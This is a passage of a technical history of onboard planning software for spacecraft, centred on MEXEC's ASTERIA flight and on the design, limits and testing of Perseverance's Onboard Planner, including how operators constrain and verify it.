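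*MEXEC* (Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, 2020) describes software to which operators send a set of tasks instead of a timed sequence. Each task contains a command, the conditions that must hold before, during or after it, and its expected effect on the satellite. The planner projects these effects forward and looks for a slot in which no condition is broken. When a task is close to its start time, the planner passes it to the executive and may no longer move it, a rule MEXEC took over from CASPER. The executive checks the real conditions before and during the task. If a condition fails, the executive can issue a prepared command at once, and the planner can add replacement tasks that operators have written beforehand.

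MEXEC used very little of this in its September 2019 flight. The team wanted to show that the software could fly safely, so it made MEXEC copy the satellite's ordinary sequences. The operations team wrote its sequences as before, and new tools translated them into tasks. Each task raised a counter by one, and the next could start only when the counter reached the right number, so MEXEC could not change the order.

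The planner also controlled little of the detail. ASTERIA's designers had left no spare memory for a planner, so the team shrank other parts of the software to free two megabytes, enough for 100 tasks. An ordinary sequence could have thousands of commands, so many tasks just started a stored sequence, which ran as before.

### Switching MEXEC off

Fault protection or the ground could stop MEXEC with a single command that cleared its remaining tasks. For this flight the team set fault protection to respond to anything unexpected, even a task that the planner could not fit into the plan. Operators would then have gone back to using sequences.

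The stop command took careful design. If fault protection shut down the planner first, a command already on its way from the executive could in theory load new tasks and restart the planner. The planner might also be slow to respond if it was in the middle of a long calculation.

Testbed runs before the flight exposed a different problem. ASTERIA reported a stored sequence as complete when it started, not when it finished. The team had also estimated the length of each task from the gaps between commands, and some estimates were too short. The next task could therefore begin while a sequence was still running. The team added a condition that no task could start until the previous sequence had ended.

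From 4 to 20 September, MEXEC ran observations of a star, the Moon, the asteroid Vesta and New York City. Every set of tasks ran in order, though the satellite's clock occasionally made a task a second late. The flight was meant to reproduce the timed sequences, so it did not test whether MEXEC is a more flexible way to command a spacecraft, although JPL presents it as a demonstration of that. Troesch and colleagues themselves write that the flight did not seriously exercise the planner. It did show that MEXEC could work with existing flight software, which was reasonable to establish before giving it more to decide.

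### The experiment that stayed on the ground

The team had planned a second flight in which MEXEC would replan, but ASTERIA stopped communicating three months before its expected end, so the team ran the experiment on a testbed instead.

It addressed a real problem for the satellite. Outside forces gradually built up momentum in ASTERIA's reaction wheels. Too much would make the satellite lose control of its pointing, so at a set threshold fault protection put it in safe mode and reset it. The satellite then missed its upcoming observations, and operators had to use radio contacts for recovery instead of collecting data. To avoid this, they scheduled observations conservatively.

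MEXEC monitored momentum against a lower threshold than the regular fault protection used, so that it would react first, much as Remote Agent had been set to do. If momentum stayed too high, the executive started a sequence to shed it, and the planner removed the waiting observations until momentum had fallen far enough to put them back. Radio contacts still went ahead unless fault protection had already been triggered.

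| | In orbit, September 2019 | On the testbed |
|---|---|---|
| What MEXEC could change | Nothing in the order of tasks | Whether and when observations ran |
| Response to trouble | Clear all tasks and stop | Shed momentum, then plan again |
| Result | All tasks ran in order | Four recoveries, no safe mode |

In the testbed run, momentum crossed the threshold only between tasks, and it fell again in time for every task to run. The experiment showed that MEXEC could detect the problem and recover, but it did not test what would happen if momentum crossed the threshold during an observation. The team had also chosen the thresholds to suit the simulator's behaviour.

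ASTERIA's team was more cautious than the low cost of a failure alone would suggest. IPEX had flown a planner with a long record, and the satellite was designed around it. MEXEC was new to space and had to fit into software written to run command sequences. The difference suggests that a planner's record affected a team's caution at least as much as the price of the spacecraft did.

### CogniSAT-6 and a decision in about a minute

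The companies Ubotica and Open Cosmos launched CogniSAT-6, another six-unit CubeSat, in March 2024. It orbits at about 500 kilometres and has a camera that records many narrow bands of light, a processor for image analysis and a radio link to other satellites. In July 2025 JPL reported using it for a first test of dynamic targeting, in which a satellite looks at the ground ahead and decides whether, or where, to point its instrument.

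CogniSAT-6 has no separate camera for looking ahead, so it tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees to photograph ground roughly 500 kilometres ahead, which it will reach in a little over a minute. In that time, the software has to check this image for cloud and turn the satellite back. If the ground is clear, the satellite takes the main image. Otherwise, it can skip that image to save storage.

On EO-1, the analysis of one image could only affect a later one, often on another orbit, whereas here it affects the picture the satellite is about to take. That leaves too little time for anyone on Earth to review the decision, so people control it by setting the rule beforehand and choosing when the software may run. The July test was one of a series of short trials, not routine operation, and it covered cloud avoidance. Searching for storms, fires and eruptions was planned but not yet tested.

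### FAME and requests between satellites

EO-1's sensorweb had already used observations from one satellite to request pictures from another, but ground software handled the requests. JPL's FAME programme is meant to do this across many more spacecraft, with more of the analysis onboard. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes self-cueing and cross-cueing. In self-cueing, a satellite's own data trigger its next observation, as in dynamic targeting. In cross-cueing, one satellite's data trigger an observation by another.

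Flights began in autumn 2024 and were planned to continue for three years, until about autumn 2027. The programme could include up to 50 assets, but Chien does not say how many had taken part by autumn 2025 and gives no results. The programme uses federated scheduling, which spreads the planning over several systems instead of one central planner. This can let each satellite's operator, or its own scheduler, reject a request, as CASPER could reject sensorweb requests on EO-1.

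### CADRE, still waiting to fly at the end of 2025

CADRE is three suitcase-sized rovers that JPL built to explore the Moon as a team, with MEXEC onboard. People on Earth would give the team a general task, such as mapping an area. The rovers would choose a leader to divide the work, and each rover would plan its own part. This would delegate more than ASTERIA did, because the software would decide which rover does what as well as when. JPL classes CADRE as a technology demonstration and designed the rovers to work for about one lunar day, or 14 Earth days.

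In February 2025 Reich and Chien listed CADRE's flight as scheduled for that year, but the rovers had not flown by the end of 2025. At that point Intuitive Machines planned to launch them on a commercial lander in 2026.

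## Perseverance: what the onboard planner may change and what operators fix

Perseverance landed in February 2021 and at first ran on master sequences, like Curiosity. On 5 October 2023 its operators replaced them with the Onboard Planner (OBP), scheduling software that runs on the rover's main computer. Simple Planner is JPL's name for OBP together with its ground tools and procedures.

Operators still choose every activity and write its commands. OBP decides when each activity runs, when to heat the motors and instruments, and when the rover sleeps. Since spring 2024 it has also been allowed to change the order of activities and to run ones that operators marked as optional.

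### The plan file

Operators send OBP a plan file in place of a master sequence. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, show one afternoon's work in both forms:

| Block of work | Master sequence | Plan file |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science, such as photographing distant rocks | Start at 11:54:30, clean up at 13:05:38 | Between 11:30 and 13:30, expected to take 53 minutes, with the mast and cameras warm |
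| Drive | Start at 13:12:34, clean up at 15:10:21 | After the remote science, with the wheel motors warm, and not during a relay contact |
| Pictures after the drive | Start at 15:19:50, clean up at 15:53:54 | After the drive, and not at the same time as the remote science |

The master sequence also wakes the computer at 11:42:03, starts managing the heaters at 11:50:42 and shuts the computer down at 15:59:12. With the plan file, OBP chooses those times. The master sequence sets aside 71 minutes for science that should take 53, while the plan file gives the expected 53 minutes and a window with room for delays.

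Operators still write the sequences, and each entry in the plan file points to one of them. The entry gives the activity's priority, its expected duration and power use, the parts of the rover it needs, and which of those parts must be warm. It also sets an earliest start, a latest start and a cutoff, the time by which the activity must stop. OBP runs a cleanup sequence if it has to stop an activity, whereas under a master sequence cleanup always ran.

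Some limits apply to the whole plan. Operators can set a minimum battery charge for the day and a minimum charge for when the next plan takes over. They can also limit how much power the rover draws at any moment.

Dependencies link one activity to the outcome of another. Parjan and Gaines describe three conditions in the first release. An activity can wait until another has finished, has finished successfully, or has either finished or not been scheduled. If the pictures in the table depend on the drive, and OBP cannot schedule the drive because its sequence never reached the rover, then under the "finished" condition the pictures are not scheduled either. Under "finished or not scheduled", the rover takes them from its old position. Operators have to decide in advance whether those pictures would be worth having.

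A condition can also refer to an activity that doesn't exist, perhaps because of a typing error. If the activity is in neither the current plan nor the previous two, OBP treats the condition as unmet, even if the condition was that the activity had not run. The mistake can therefore prevent the activity with that condition from running, but cannot make it start too soon.

### How the scheduler fills the day

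OBP consists of two programs, a scheduler and a controller. The scheduler takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it follows these steps:

1. It starts with all the times at which operators allow the activity to begin.
2. It removes times that would break a dependency or a resource limit, using projections of battery charge, power draw and other resources.
3. It checks whether the necessary heating and a workable pattern of waking and sleeping would fit.
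4. It places the activity if it can, and then takes the next one.

According to Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, the scheduler never moves or deletes an activity once it has placed it. Programmers call this a greedy algorithm, because it makes each choice without looking ahead to later ones.

This can leave out activities that would have fit. Suppose a panorama has top priority and may start at any time between 12:00 and 15:00, while a lower-priority movie may start only at 12:00, and both need the camera mast. The scheduler puts the panorama at 12:00 and cannot fit the movie, although starting the panorama half an hour later would have made room for both. Remote Agent could have backtracked, and CASPER could have moved the panorama. With OBP, operators have to avoid the problem by giving the movie higher priority or opening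 the panorama's window later.

While Perseverance's onboard planner (OBP) is building a schedule, a less important activity cannot push out a more important one. CASPER, by contrast, could delete requested observations to resolve a conflict. OBP can still leave an activity out of its next schedule if, for example, the battery is lower than expected or an activity it depended on has failed.

OBP also does little to save energy by choosing a better time of day. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the team trained operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, activities would start as early as their windows allow, even if this uses more energy. Starting early can require more heating because the motors are colder. The team therefore wanted the ground tools to look for energy savings within the windows and write the result into the plan in a form that OBP could follow.

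Operators can put up to 100 activities in a plan, but scheduling takes longer with more activities, so the scheduler works on a smaller group called the considered set. The others stay in a "hopper" and join the set as earlier activities finish. The scheduler reserves no time or energy for activities still in the hopper. The team had planned to add the hopper in the second release, but added it earlier when tests showed that plans covering several sols needed more activities than expected.

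### Small changes without a new schedule

Building a schedule can take tens of seconds, but operators expect activities to start and stop within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, gives this as the reason for a separate controller, which runs about once a second and can change start times without waiting for the scheduler.

- If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller pulls that activity forward.
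- If an activity is not ready when it is due, the controller pushes it later.
- If the delay becomes too long, the controller vetoes the activity, and the scheduler looks for another time for it.

An activity is ready only if its window is open, its dependencies are met, and the resources it needs are available. The controller also checks real temperatures, so a motor that is colder than predicted gets more heating before it moves.

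Larger changes need a new schedule. The scheduler runs when a plan takes over and when the rover wakes up. It also runs when an activity fails, is vetoed, has to be stopped, or finishes much earlier or later than planned. A timer starts it about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien report that it ran between 5 and 55 times a sol in flight, averaging about 16.

OBP shares a 133 MHz processor with about 90 other software tasks, including the program that finds a safe path during drives. If OBP had a low priority, other tasks would keep interrupting it and its schedules would arrive late, but if it had a high priority, it could hold up more important work. The team gave it a medium priority, just above the navigation program, so that it could revise the day's schedule during a drive. This is acceptable only because OBP runs fairly rarely, and a throttle stops it from running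 too often.

The scheduler takes time to run, so if it placed an activity five seconds ahead and took ten seconds to finish, the activity would already be late. The scheduler therefore cannot place new activities in the commit window, a short period beginning at the present. The controller handles activities already due to start in that period and decides whether they are ready. CASPER's equivalent window on EO-1 was 40 minutes. OBP's designers aimed for an estimated run time under 30 seconds, with a hard limit of 60 seconds. In its first year on Mars, the scheduler took six seconds on average.

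### Heating and sleep

Perseverance gets its electricity from a radioisotope generator, which charges a battery. Being awake uses more power than the generator supplies, so the rover naps during the day. OBP chooses when each nap starts and ends, and must keep the rover awake for most activities.

Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of OBP. A motor takes longer to warm up in the cold morning than in the afternoon. Activities close together in time can share the heat if they use the same parts of the rover. Some heaters can run while the computer is asleep, which the team calls dream mode, but others need it awake. At some times of day it is too cold to warm a device enough.

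To keep the calculation manageable, the scheduler divides the day into ten-minute intervals and assumes that the temperature stays constant within each one. The controller later corrects for the real temperature. A master sequence has to start heating early enough for the coldest likely day, but OBP can start later if the rover is warm.

When Perseverance finishes its activities early, it does not always sleep for the rest of the day. The battery charges during sleep, and when it is nearly full, OBP keeps the computer on to prevent overcharging. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, notes that these waking periods can leave the battery lower than if the rover had burned off the surplus in resistors.

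### One afternoon, run short and run long

The afternoon that Connell and colleagues describe shows how the two programs work together. The master-sequence times below are theirs, rounded to the minute. The other times and durations are invented, except the 53 minutes expected for the science. The computer uses 60 watts whenever it is awake.

| | Master sequence | OBP's first schedule | Short day | Long day |
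|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 11:54–13:05 | 11:54–12:47 | 11:54–12:37 | 11:54–13:09 |
| Drive | 13:12–15:10 | 12:47–14:22 | 12:40–14:05 | 13:10–14:45 |
| Pictures after the drive | 15:20–15:54 | 14:22–14:47 | 14:05–14:30 | 14:45–15:10 |
| Computer off | 15:59 | 14:52 | 14:35 | 15:15 |
| Computer's energy use from 11:42 | 257 Wh | 190 Wh | 173 Wh | 213 Wh |

On the short day, the science finishes at 12:37, ten minutes early. The controller checks whether the drive can start. Its window is open, but the wheel motors are still slightly cold. They are warm at 12:40, and the controller starts the drive then, seven minutes early. The early finish has also triggered the scheduler, which moves the pictures and the shutdown earlier. The drive takes 85 minutes instead of 95, so OBP moves the pictures earlier again. The computer is off by 14:35.

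This saves 84 Wh compared with the master sequence, but only 17 Wh of that comes from activities finishing early. The other 67 Wh comes from letting the rover sleep through margin it usually doesn't need, and OBP would have saved that much even if every prediction had been right. Curiosity's 28 percent under-run suggests that there was plenty of this time to recover.

On the long day, the science takes 75 minutes and ends at 13:09. The master sequence would have cut it off at 13:05, but the cutoff in the plan file is 13:20. The drive is due at 12:47. The controller delays it for 15 minutes, then vetoes it, and the scheduler looks for a new time. The drive starts at 13:10, a minute after the science ends. The computer still uses 44 Wh less than under the master sequence. Keeping the wheel motors warm during the wait, with heaters that draw 40 watts, would reduce the saving to about 29 Wh.

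The cutoff protects the drive. If the drive has to start by 13:30 and cleanup after the science takes up to ten minutes, the science has to stop by 13:20. Under a master sequence, the gap between activities protected the drive automatically. Chien explains that with less margin, operators have to add a cutoff wherever a long activity could make a later one miss its deadline. If they forget, the rover may finish its science but miss its drive.

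Early shutdown saved far more energy on two real sols. When attempts to collect a rock sample failed on sols 942 and 947, OBP switched the rover off after each one. Moffi and colleagues estimate that this saved about 1,000 Wh, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. The rover could try again the next sol instead of recharging.

### What simplicity made easier to approve

Moffi and colleagues say that OBP is not an optimal planner. The team targeted the largest sources of waste and accepted that the rover would leave some time and energy unused. OBP also had to fit within software inherited from Curiosity and a fixed development schedule. It takes up about five percent of Perseverance's flight software and less than one percent of its memory.

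A simple scheduler is also easier to reason about. Engineers could show that it always finishes, because it considers a limited number of activities in turn, checks a limited number of intervals, and never goes back to undo a choice. This is harder to prove for a planner like CASPER, because one repair can cause another conflict.

Scheduling motor heating had threatened this guarantee. A motor's warm-up time depends on when heating starts, but the scheduler needs the warm-up time to choose when to start. An earlier design used a root-finding algorithm, which searches for the answer step by step. The team replaced it with a lookup table, so the scheduler always finds the answer in the same amount of time.

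Engineers also wrote a formula for how much computing a scheduling run could need. For large plans, its largest term is [8 + 128(1 + *p*)³]*n*³, where *n* is the number of activities and *p* is the number of heating periods that precede them. Doubling the number of activities multiplies this term by eight, which helps explain why the considered set has a maximum size.

The team kept the commit window at a fixed length because it decided that adjusting the window for each scheduling run was not worth the extra code and testing. Runs get shorter as the day goes on and fewer activities remain, so a fixed window is longer than necessary for much of the day. JPL engineers built a second model that predicted each run's length from the number of activities, the expected heating and the length of the previous run. OBP could have used these predictions to adjust the window. The controller already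 recovered some of the lost time by pulling activities forward when the scheduler finished early.

Reich and Chien list the proof and the runtime models among their informal methods. Neither shows whether a schedule is good or whether the heating tables are right. Operators needed tests to check both, first on the ground and then on Mars.

### Decisions OBP cannot make

Operators set the radio contacts, and OBP does not control them. The flight software checks that the plan file and the running plan are consistent with these contacts. To put the rover to sleep, OBP sends a request to the same program that handles sleep commands from Earth. That program checks that the sleep period won't interfere with a contact.

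OBP starts sequences that operators have written, as a master sequence would, and does not move the wheels or fire the laser itself. The rover's existing protections still apply, including the checks on conflicting activities and the monitors for power, battery charge and temperature. Engineers designed many of these to catch mistakes in commands sent by people, and OBP's mistakes trigger them in the same way. The team also added new monitors for battery charge and for errors in the plan.

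According to Hazelrig and colleagues, operators also do not write plans that branch into different kinds of sol, so the rover will not drill on a day when it was supposed to drive. One reason the paper gives is that the team does not have time to plan and write sequences for several versions of a day.

### SP1: flexible times in a nearly fixed order

In the first release, SP1, operators let OBP control times, heating and sleep but kept the order of activities nearly fixed. Waldram compares SP1 to an accordion because the plan could shrink or stretch as activities took less or more time. When a block of work finished early, the rover could sleep and save energy for later sols.

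Most of the restrictions were in the plan file. Ground software added dependencies to every plan to keep activities in order and reduce overlap, and time limits to control how far activities could move. Connell and colleagues say this extra development was worth the effort because it built trust and let the team test the planner in stages. Operators could also lift some restrictions by leaving those constraints out, once engineers had tested the functions this would enable.

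The rules for time windows were also strict at first. OBP schedules blocks that may contain several observations, each with its own window. If one observation may run from 11:00 to 13:00 and another from 12:00 to 15:00, the safest window for the block is the overlap, from 12:00 to 13:00. The team initially used only overlaps to avoid breaking promises to the scientists, but this left many blocks with very little freedom. The science and instrument teams then agreed to a looser rule that they expected to work 99 percent of the time.

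The rover could not always use the energy SP1 saved. In SP1's first months, the rover had to burn off about 20 percent of the savings because the battery was too full to store them, according to Parjan and Gaines. Operators could use that energy only if OBP could spend it on the same sol.

### SP2: new order, longer drives and optional activities

The second release, SP2, gave OBP that freedom. Hazelrig and colleagues say the last capabilities the operations team wanted were available by May 2024.

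The onboard planner can now reorder activities, as long as it respects the windows and dependencies in the plan file. Operators therefore have to specify any order that matters. Under SP1, the ground software largely enforced that order for them.

Drives can start as soon as the wheel motors are warm and earlier work is finished. When the rover will steer itself, operators limit the drive's length so that the predicted battery charge does not fall below 40 percent. The battery usually has more charge than predicted, so the drive can last longer. It still has to end by a set time of day, and its own sequence can stop it if the battery runs too low. Some of this benefit came before SP2. In autumn 2023, under SP1, one drive went 70 metres further than predicted.

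The ground team's power model does not count optional activities, so a plan can include more work than the model predicts the battery can support. Hazelrig and colleagues jokingly call this lying to the model. The model still overestimates how long the rover will be awake and idle. Atmospheric observations are a common choice for optional activities, most of which have run.

### Capabilities that operators never switched on

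OBP can do more than operators allow. Waldram names six capabilities that the mission has not used and does not intend to use. Hazelrig and colleagues had ranked 16 of OBP's functions by usefulness, based on the time and energy they would save and the science they would add. Five of the six are on that list:

| Capability | What OBP could have done | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred time | Aim for a particular start time within an activity's window | 8 |
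| Data-volume limits | Check how much data an extra activity would add before running it | 10 |
| Switch groups | Choose between versions of an activity that need more or less time and energy | 11 |
| Expanding activities | Continue an activity until time or energy ran out | 12 |
| Pause for a relay contact | Interrupt an activity during a contact and then resume it | 13 |
| Complex dependencies | Combine many conditions with "and" and "or" | Not listed |

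The seven highest-ranked functions include automatic sleep, automatic heating, reordering and optional activities. The functions that stayed off all ranked eighth or lower.

Waldram says the reasons varied, but in every case the benefit did not justify the work of testing the function, preparing operators to use it and rehearsing it. Moffi and colleagues say that checking data volume would not have gained enough. For dependencies, Connell and colleagues say their tools offer operators fewer options than the flight software supports because they wanted something people could use in a short planning shift. They also mention the mental load on operators as a reason not to add features.

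A planned third release, SP3, would have added pausing for relay contacts and extended OBP's use with the instruments on the rover's arm. The team concluded that a simpler version of Simple Planner already met the mission's goals.

Drives now run longer, but operators set the limits by giving each drive a long time allowance and writing the stopping rules into its sequence. This appears to differ from a true expanding activity, in which the planner itself would extend the drive, or any other activity, to use up spare energy.

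### Where the hardware needed exceptions

Flexible timing does not suit some parts of Perseverance, such as the sample handling arm, which moves sample tubes inside the rover. Waldram reports that switching the arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm. This can make its force measurements less accurate, trigger fault protection or damage the hardware. Operators therefore keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, even when OBP would otherwise have it sleep between them.

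Another is SHERLOC, an instrument on the robotic arm that uses a laser to look for organic molecules and minerals. Its permitted temperature range is narrow, and only a few sensors track its complicated pattern of heating. Waldram says that SHERLOC does not work well with the flexible heating that OBP uses elsewhere.

Chien and Gaines nevertheless both credit OBP with better SHERLOC measurements. Under a master sequence, the instrument was often warmer than ideal because of cautious predictions. OBP can start heating later on a warm day and take the measurement as soon as SHERLOC is ready, if operators have allowed the measurement time to change. The two accounts are compatible if SHERLOC benefits from more accurate heating but needs tighter limits than other instruments.

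Heated activities with narrow windows caused a more general problem. If a motor is colder than expected, the controller delays the activity, which may then miss its window even though nothing is broken. For each heated activity that can move by less than 15 minutes, the ground software now adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and warms the hardware in time. Chien notes that this uses extra energy. At the 60 watts for the computer and 40 watts for the heaters in the example above, those 20 minutes would take about 33 Wh, so operators use part of the energy OBP saves to make sure that the activity runs.

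## Perseverance: tests and rehearsals before the planner took control

According to Moffi and colleagues, one aim of Simple Planner was for operators to begin using it 90 days after landing, in May 2021, but they began in October 2023. JPL had tested an early version of the whole system in August 2018, but paused the work in April 2020, ten months before the landing, and resumed it in May 2022.

The pause probably happened because the rest of the ground system was not ready and the onboard planner was less urgent. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the operations team was writing most of its software from scratch. Until about six months before landing, nobody had fully worked out what the team still needed just to run the rover on master sequences.

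Some of the work evidently continued. Reich and Chien write that OBP's test campaign began in October 2021, and Parjan and Gaines, who both took part, say most of the testing for SP1 was done in spring 2022.

### Replaying real sols

The delay gave the testers data that they would not have had in May 2021, drawn from what Reich and Chien put at about 500 sols of operation with master sequences. The data included real plans for driving, remote science, work with the instruments on the arm and sample collection. It also included records of how long activities had taken, how warm the hardware had been and how much charge the battery had held. Several testers also had experience running the rover day to day.

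The testers converted plans from sols 100 to 600 into plan files and ran them in simulation with the onboard planner (OBP) in control. Some of the plans came from the Rapid Traverse campaign in spring 2022, when the mission concentrated on driving. For those sols, the testers also compared how far the rover would have driven under OBP and under master sequences, and used the telemetry to estimate how much energy OBP could save.

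Because it had these plans and records, the team dropped formal Monte Carlo testing. In a Monte Carlo test, a computer simulates the same plan many times with randomly drawn durations, temperatures and battery levels, and engineers count how often something goes wrong. EO-1's stochastic tests worked similarly. Reich and Chien say that Monte Carlo testing would have been critical if the mission had used OBP from landing.

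Recorded sols are a good source of input values. Before landing, engineers would have had to guess how much a drive's duration varied, but by 2022 they could look it up. Random draws, however, also produce combinations that have not happened yet. A replayed sol supplies only one combination, so a cold morning, a weak battery and a failed drive would appear together only if they had coincided on Mars or a tester had thought to combine them. Sols 100 to 600 also cover only about three quarters of a Martian year.

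The records had another gap because they came from a rover following a master sequence. If OBP starts a drive an hour earlier than the master sequence did, the motors will be at a different temperature from the one in the telemetry, and engineers have to supply the right temperature themselves.

### Testing one function at a time

The team relied mainly on functional tests, each of which checks a single capability, and used replays as a second line of testing. The EO-1 and IPEX teams had mostly run whole scenarios. Reich and Chien judged scenarios insufficient for Perseverance because it is more complex than those satellites, its surroundings vary more and its activities are harder to predict. Its schedule can also branch at many points, so the team could not test every outcome. If each of the roughly 16 scheduling runs in a sol had only two possible results, one plan could play out in 2¹⁶,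 or about 65,000, ways.

Small tests are also easier to judge. A full sol may have several acceptable schedules, so an engineer who sees an unexpected one has to work out whether it is wrong. If a test has only a few activities and one rule, the engineer can write down the correct schedule beforehand.

One set of tests checked the considered set, the limited group of activities that the scheduler works on at any time. The testers gave OBP a plan with 20 activities and limited the considered set to ten. OBP's first schedule contained the ten activities with the highest priority and two radio contacts, which do not count towards the limit. Once five activities had run or were about to, OBP added the next five, and later the last five. In another test, the window for one activity had already passed when the plan began. OBP included the eleventh activity in its first schedule, which showed that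 the impossible one had not taken up a place in the considered set.

The team grouped its tests by capability:

- taking over from the previous plan
- managing time, energy and power
- dependencies between activities
- heating
- waking and sleeping
- starting and stopping activities
- speed of computation
- working with fault protection

Functional tests can miss faults that appear only when capabilities interact. The team tried to reduce this risk by basing its test cases on situations that operators expected on Mars, and the replays exercised all the capabilities together.

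### From a requirement to an approved result

The testers organised the work into verification activities, each a set of related test cases for particular requirements. Parjan and Gaines describe how a verification activity went:

1. Testers proposed cases, and a review with the flight software engineers decided whether they covered the requirements.
2. The testers ran the cases in a quick simulation and adjusted them.
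3. They carried out a formal run and kept all the data it produced.
4. They went through the warnings, event records and simulated telemetry, looking for anything they could not explain.
5. The leaders of the test team reviewed the results. If they approved, the results counted as evidence that OBP met the requirements.

Many test cases covered several simulated sols and left the tester with nothing to do for long stretches. The team therefore wrote software to set up a testbed, run all the cases in a verification activity, plot the resulting schedules and clean up afterwards, though people still had to read the results.

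The testers also needed to see why OBP had chosen a schedule. Recording every step would have produced too much data for the rover to send to Earth, so OBP records a snapshot of each schedule with its starting and final conditions. A diagnostic program on the ground can run the same scheduling code from those starting conditions and show each step. EO-1's engineers had replayed CASPER's decisions on a testbed in a similar way.

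### The four testbeds

The team used four testbeds, ranging from a light simulation to a complete rover. OBP's own code was real in all of them.

| Testbed | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery and heating | Motors and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation Testset | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission System Testbed | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
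| Vehicle System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Real |

Plansim let a tester quickly check whether a case would trigger the intended behaviour. Testers did most formal runs on the Workstation Testset, where OBP had to work with the rest of the rover's flight software. Several testers could use it at once, and it ran six times as fast as real time according to Parjan and Gaines, or eight times according to Reich and Chien.

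The team used the Mission System Testbed to check whether OBP would finish its calculations in time, because a workstation is much faster than the rover's processor. The team also ran some heating tests there, including tests of hardware that stays active while the rover sleeps.

The Vehicle System Testbed is a nearly identical copy of the rover on Earth. It was the only test site where OBP could start a real drive or take a real picture. The team reserved it for tests of the whole system because each test tied up a complete rover and ran in real time.

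Heating was difficult to test on any of them. When the rover sleeps during heating, its main computer hands control of the heaters to a separate electronics unit and takes it back when the rover wakes. If heating stops early, engineers cannot be sure how far the heat has spread into the device. Gaines adds that OBP may have to build a new schedule when it has started heating for some activities but not for others.

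The testers simulated these situations by feeding OBP false temperatures. They could reproduce the daily cycle of warming and cooling, or a motor that warmed more slowly than predicted. They also altered the tables that OBP uses to decide how long to heat, and changed the recorded health of a device to see how OBP would respond. They could check this way that OBP reacted correctly to a given temperature reading, but they could find out whether the tables fitted the real hardware only on Mars.

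### A chain of four activities

Parjan and Gaines list seven tests of dependencies. Most used a chain of four activities, A to D, in which each activity could depend on the one before it. The testers tried the chain with the "finished" condition and with the looser "finished or not scheduled". They then made something go wrong with C:

| What happens to C | Does D run if C must have finished? | Does D run if C must have finished or not been scheduled? |
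|---|---|---|
| C runs too long and OBP stops it | Yes | Yes |
| B runs too long and leaves no time for C | No | Yes |
| Testers never send C's sequence to the rover | No | Yes |

When OBP stops C at its cutoff, it records C as finished, because "finished" includes activities that failed or had to be stopped. D can therefore go ahead under either condition.

In a made-up example, activity B should end at 12:00, C needs 30 minutes and must end by 13:00, and D can start as late as 14:00. B actually ends at 12:40. C would then run until 13:10, so OBP leaves it out. If D may run without C, it starts at 12:40. If D can start only after C has finished, it doesn't run either.

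In the test with the missing sequence, the testers also forced A to fail. B still ran, because its condition required only that A had finished.

These tests show that OBP follows the condition operators have written, and that under the looser condition, losing one activity doesn't prevent the rest of the chain from running. They don't show which condition operators should write. For example, if C is a drive and D is a set of pictures from the new position, even the stricter condition lets D run after OBP cuts the drive short. Scientists who need pictures from the planned position would have to require that the drive succeeded.

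One test copied the mixture of conditions that the rover's drivers planned to use. Activity C required activity A to have succeeded and activity B to have finished, while activities D and E could run if the activity before them had finished or had not been scheduled. When a tester sent a command that made A fail, the onboard planner dropped C from the schedule and still ran D and E. The conditions also kept D and E from moving ahead of C while C was still in the schedule.

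In another test, of timing, activity A failed after OBP had committed to starting activity B, which depended on A. Such a test tries only one order of events, and Remote Agent had deadlocked because of an order that nobody had tried. A model checker can try all of them. Parjan and Gaines write that Perseverance's software developers, including members of the OBP team, used model checking and static analysis, in which a program searches code for errors without running it. Reich and Chien include static analysis, memory checks and code reviews in their list of methods for OBP, but not model checking, so it is unclear whether anyone used it to check the communication between OBP's scheduler and controller.

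### What the campaign counted and found

Parjan and Gaines published totals in 2024 that counted only the tests for SP1. Reich and Chien gave another set in February 2025, by which time operators were also using SP2.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification activities | 32 | 35 |
| Test cases | Not given | 182 |
| Requirements met | 154 | 139 |
| Anomalies found in testing | 57 | 59 |

The verification activities and anomalies could have increased between the two dates, but the number of requirements fell, so the two requirement counts must have used different definitions. The 2025 figure also includes written guidance for the software that was not strictly a requirement, which makes the lower total harder to explain. In both sets of figures, the typical verification activity covered four or five requirements, and the later figures give about five test cases for each.

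The team resolved all 57 anomalies in the 2024 count, either by changing the flight software or by working around the problem, for instance with a new flight rule. After a software change, the tester repeated the case that had exposed the fault. When a new release of the rover's flight software incorporated the fixes, the testers reran a large share of the earlier procedures and compared the results with those from the previous release.

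Several of the critical anomalies involved heating. The team had time to fix them and test again, whereas Remote Agent's managers had rejected some fixes because too little time remained for retesting. The wait therefore helped with fixes as well as replays. If the team had gone ahead in May 2021, it would probably have had to accept more workarounds or leave more of OBP switched off.

### Two rehearsals with the rover's twin, 2022

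JPL used thread tests to check that people outside the test team knew how to write a plan file, because a verification activity could pass even if none of them did. A thread test followed a piece of work from one team to the next, using the tools and procedures of real operations. Waldram describes two large thread tests for Simple Planner.

The test of 12–14 July 2022 was limited to remote science. Staff planned the observations, checked the plan file in a ground simulator that runs the rover's flight software, sent it to the Earth twin and examined the data that came back. Unlike the functional tests, the test connected the ground tools, OBP and real hardware. But staff did little of the longer-term planning that normally comes first, and the test allowed only a few kinds of activity.

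The test of 14–17 November 2022 included more of the planning cycle. It started with a look-ahead plan, and staff chose targets for the rover's robotic work. OBP controlled a drive for the first time, and the rover steered itself. The team then examined the results and held a second planning session.

That second session added a new test, which was to build a plan that followed one run under OBP. Under a master sequence, planners can usually predict fairly well when the previous plan's activities ended. After a plan under OBP, they have to find out from the data what the rover did and when, and start the next plan from there. Reich and Chien nevertheless call both rehearsals only a partial validation of OBP in operations.

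### Three trials on Mars, May to July 2023

OBP next ran on Perseverance itself, in three trials that JPL called first-time activities. Waldram explains that the trials were meant to confirm that the software worked on the rover and so show that the testbed results applied to it.

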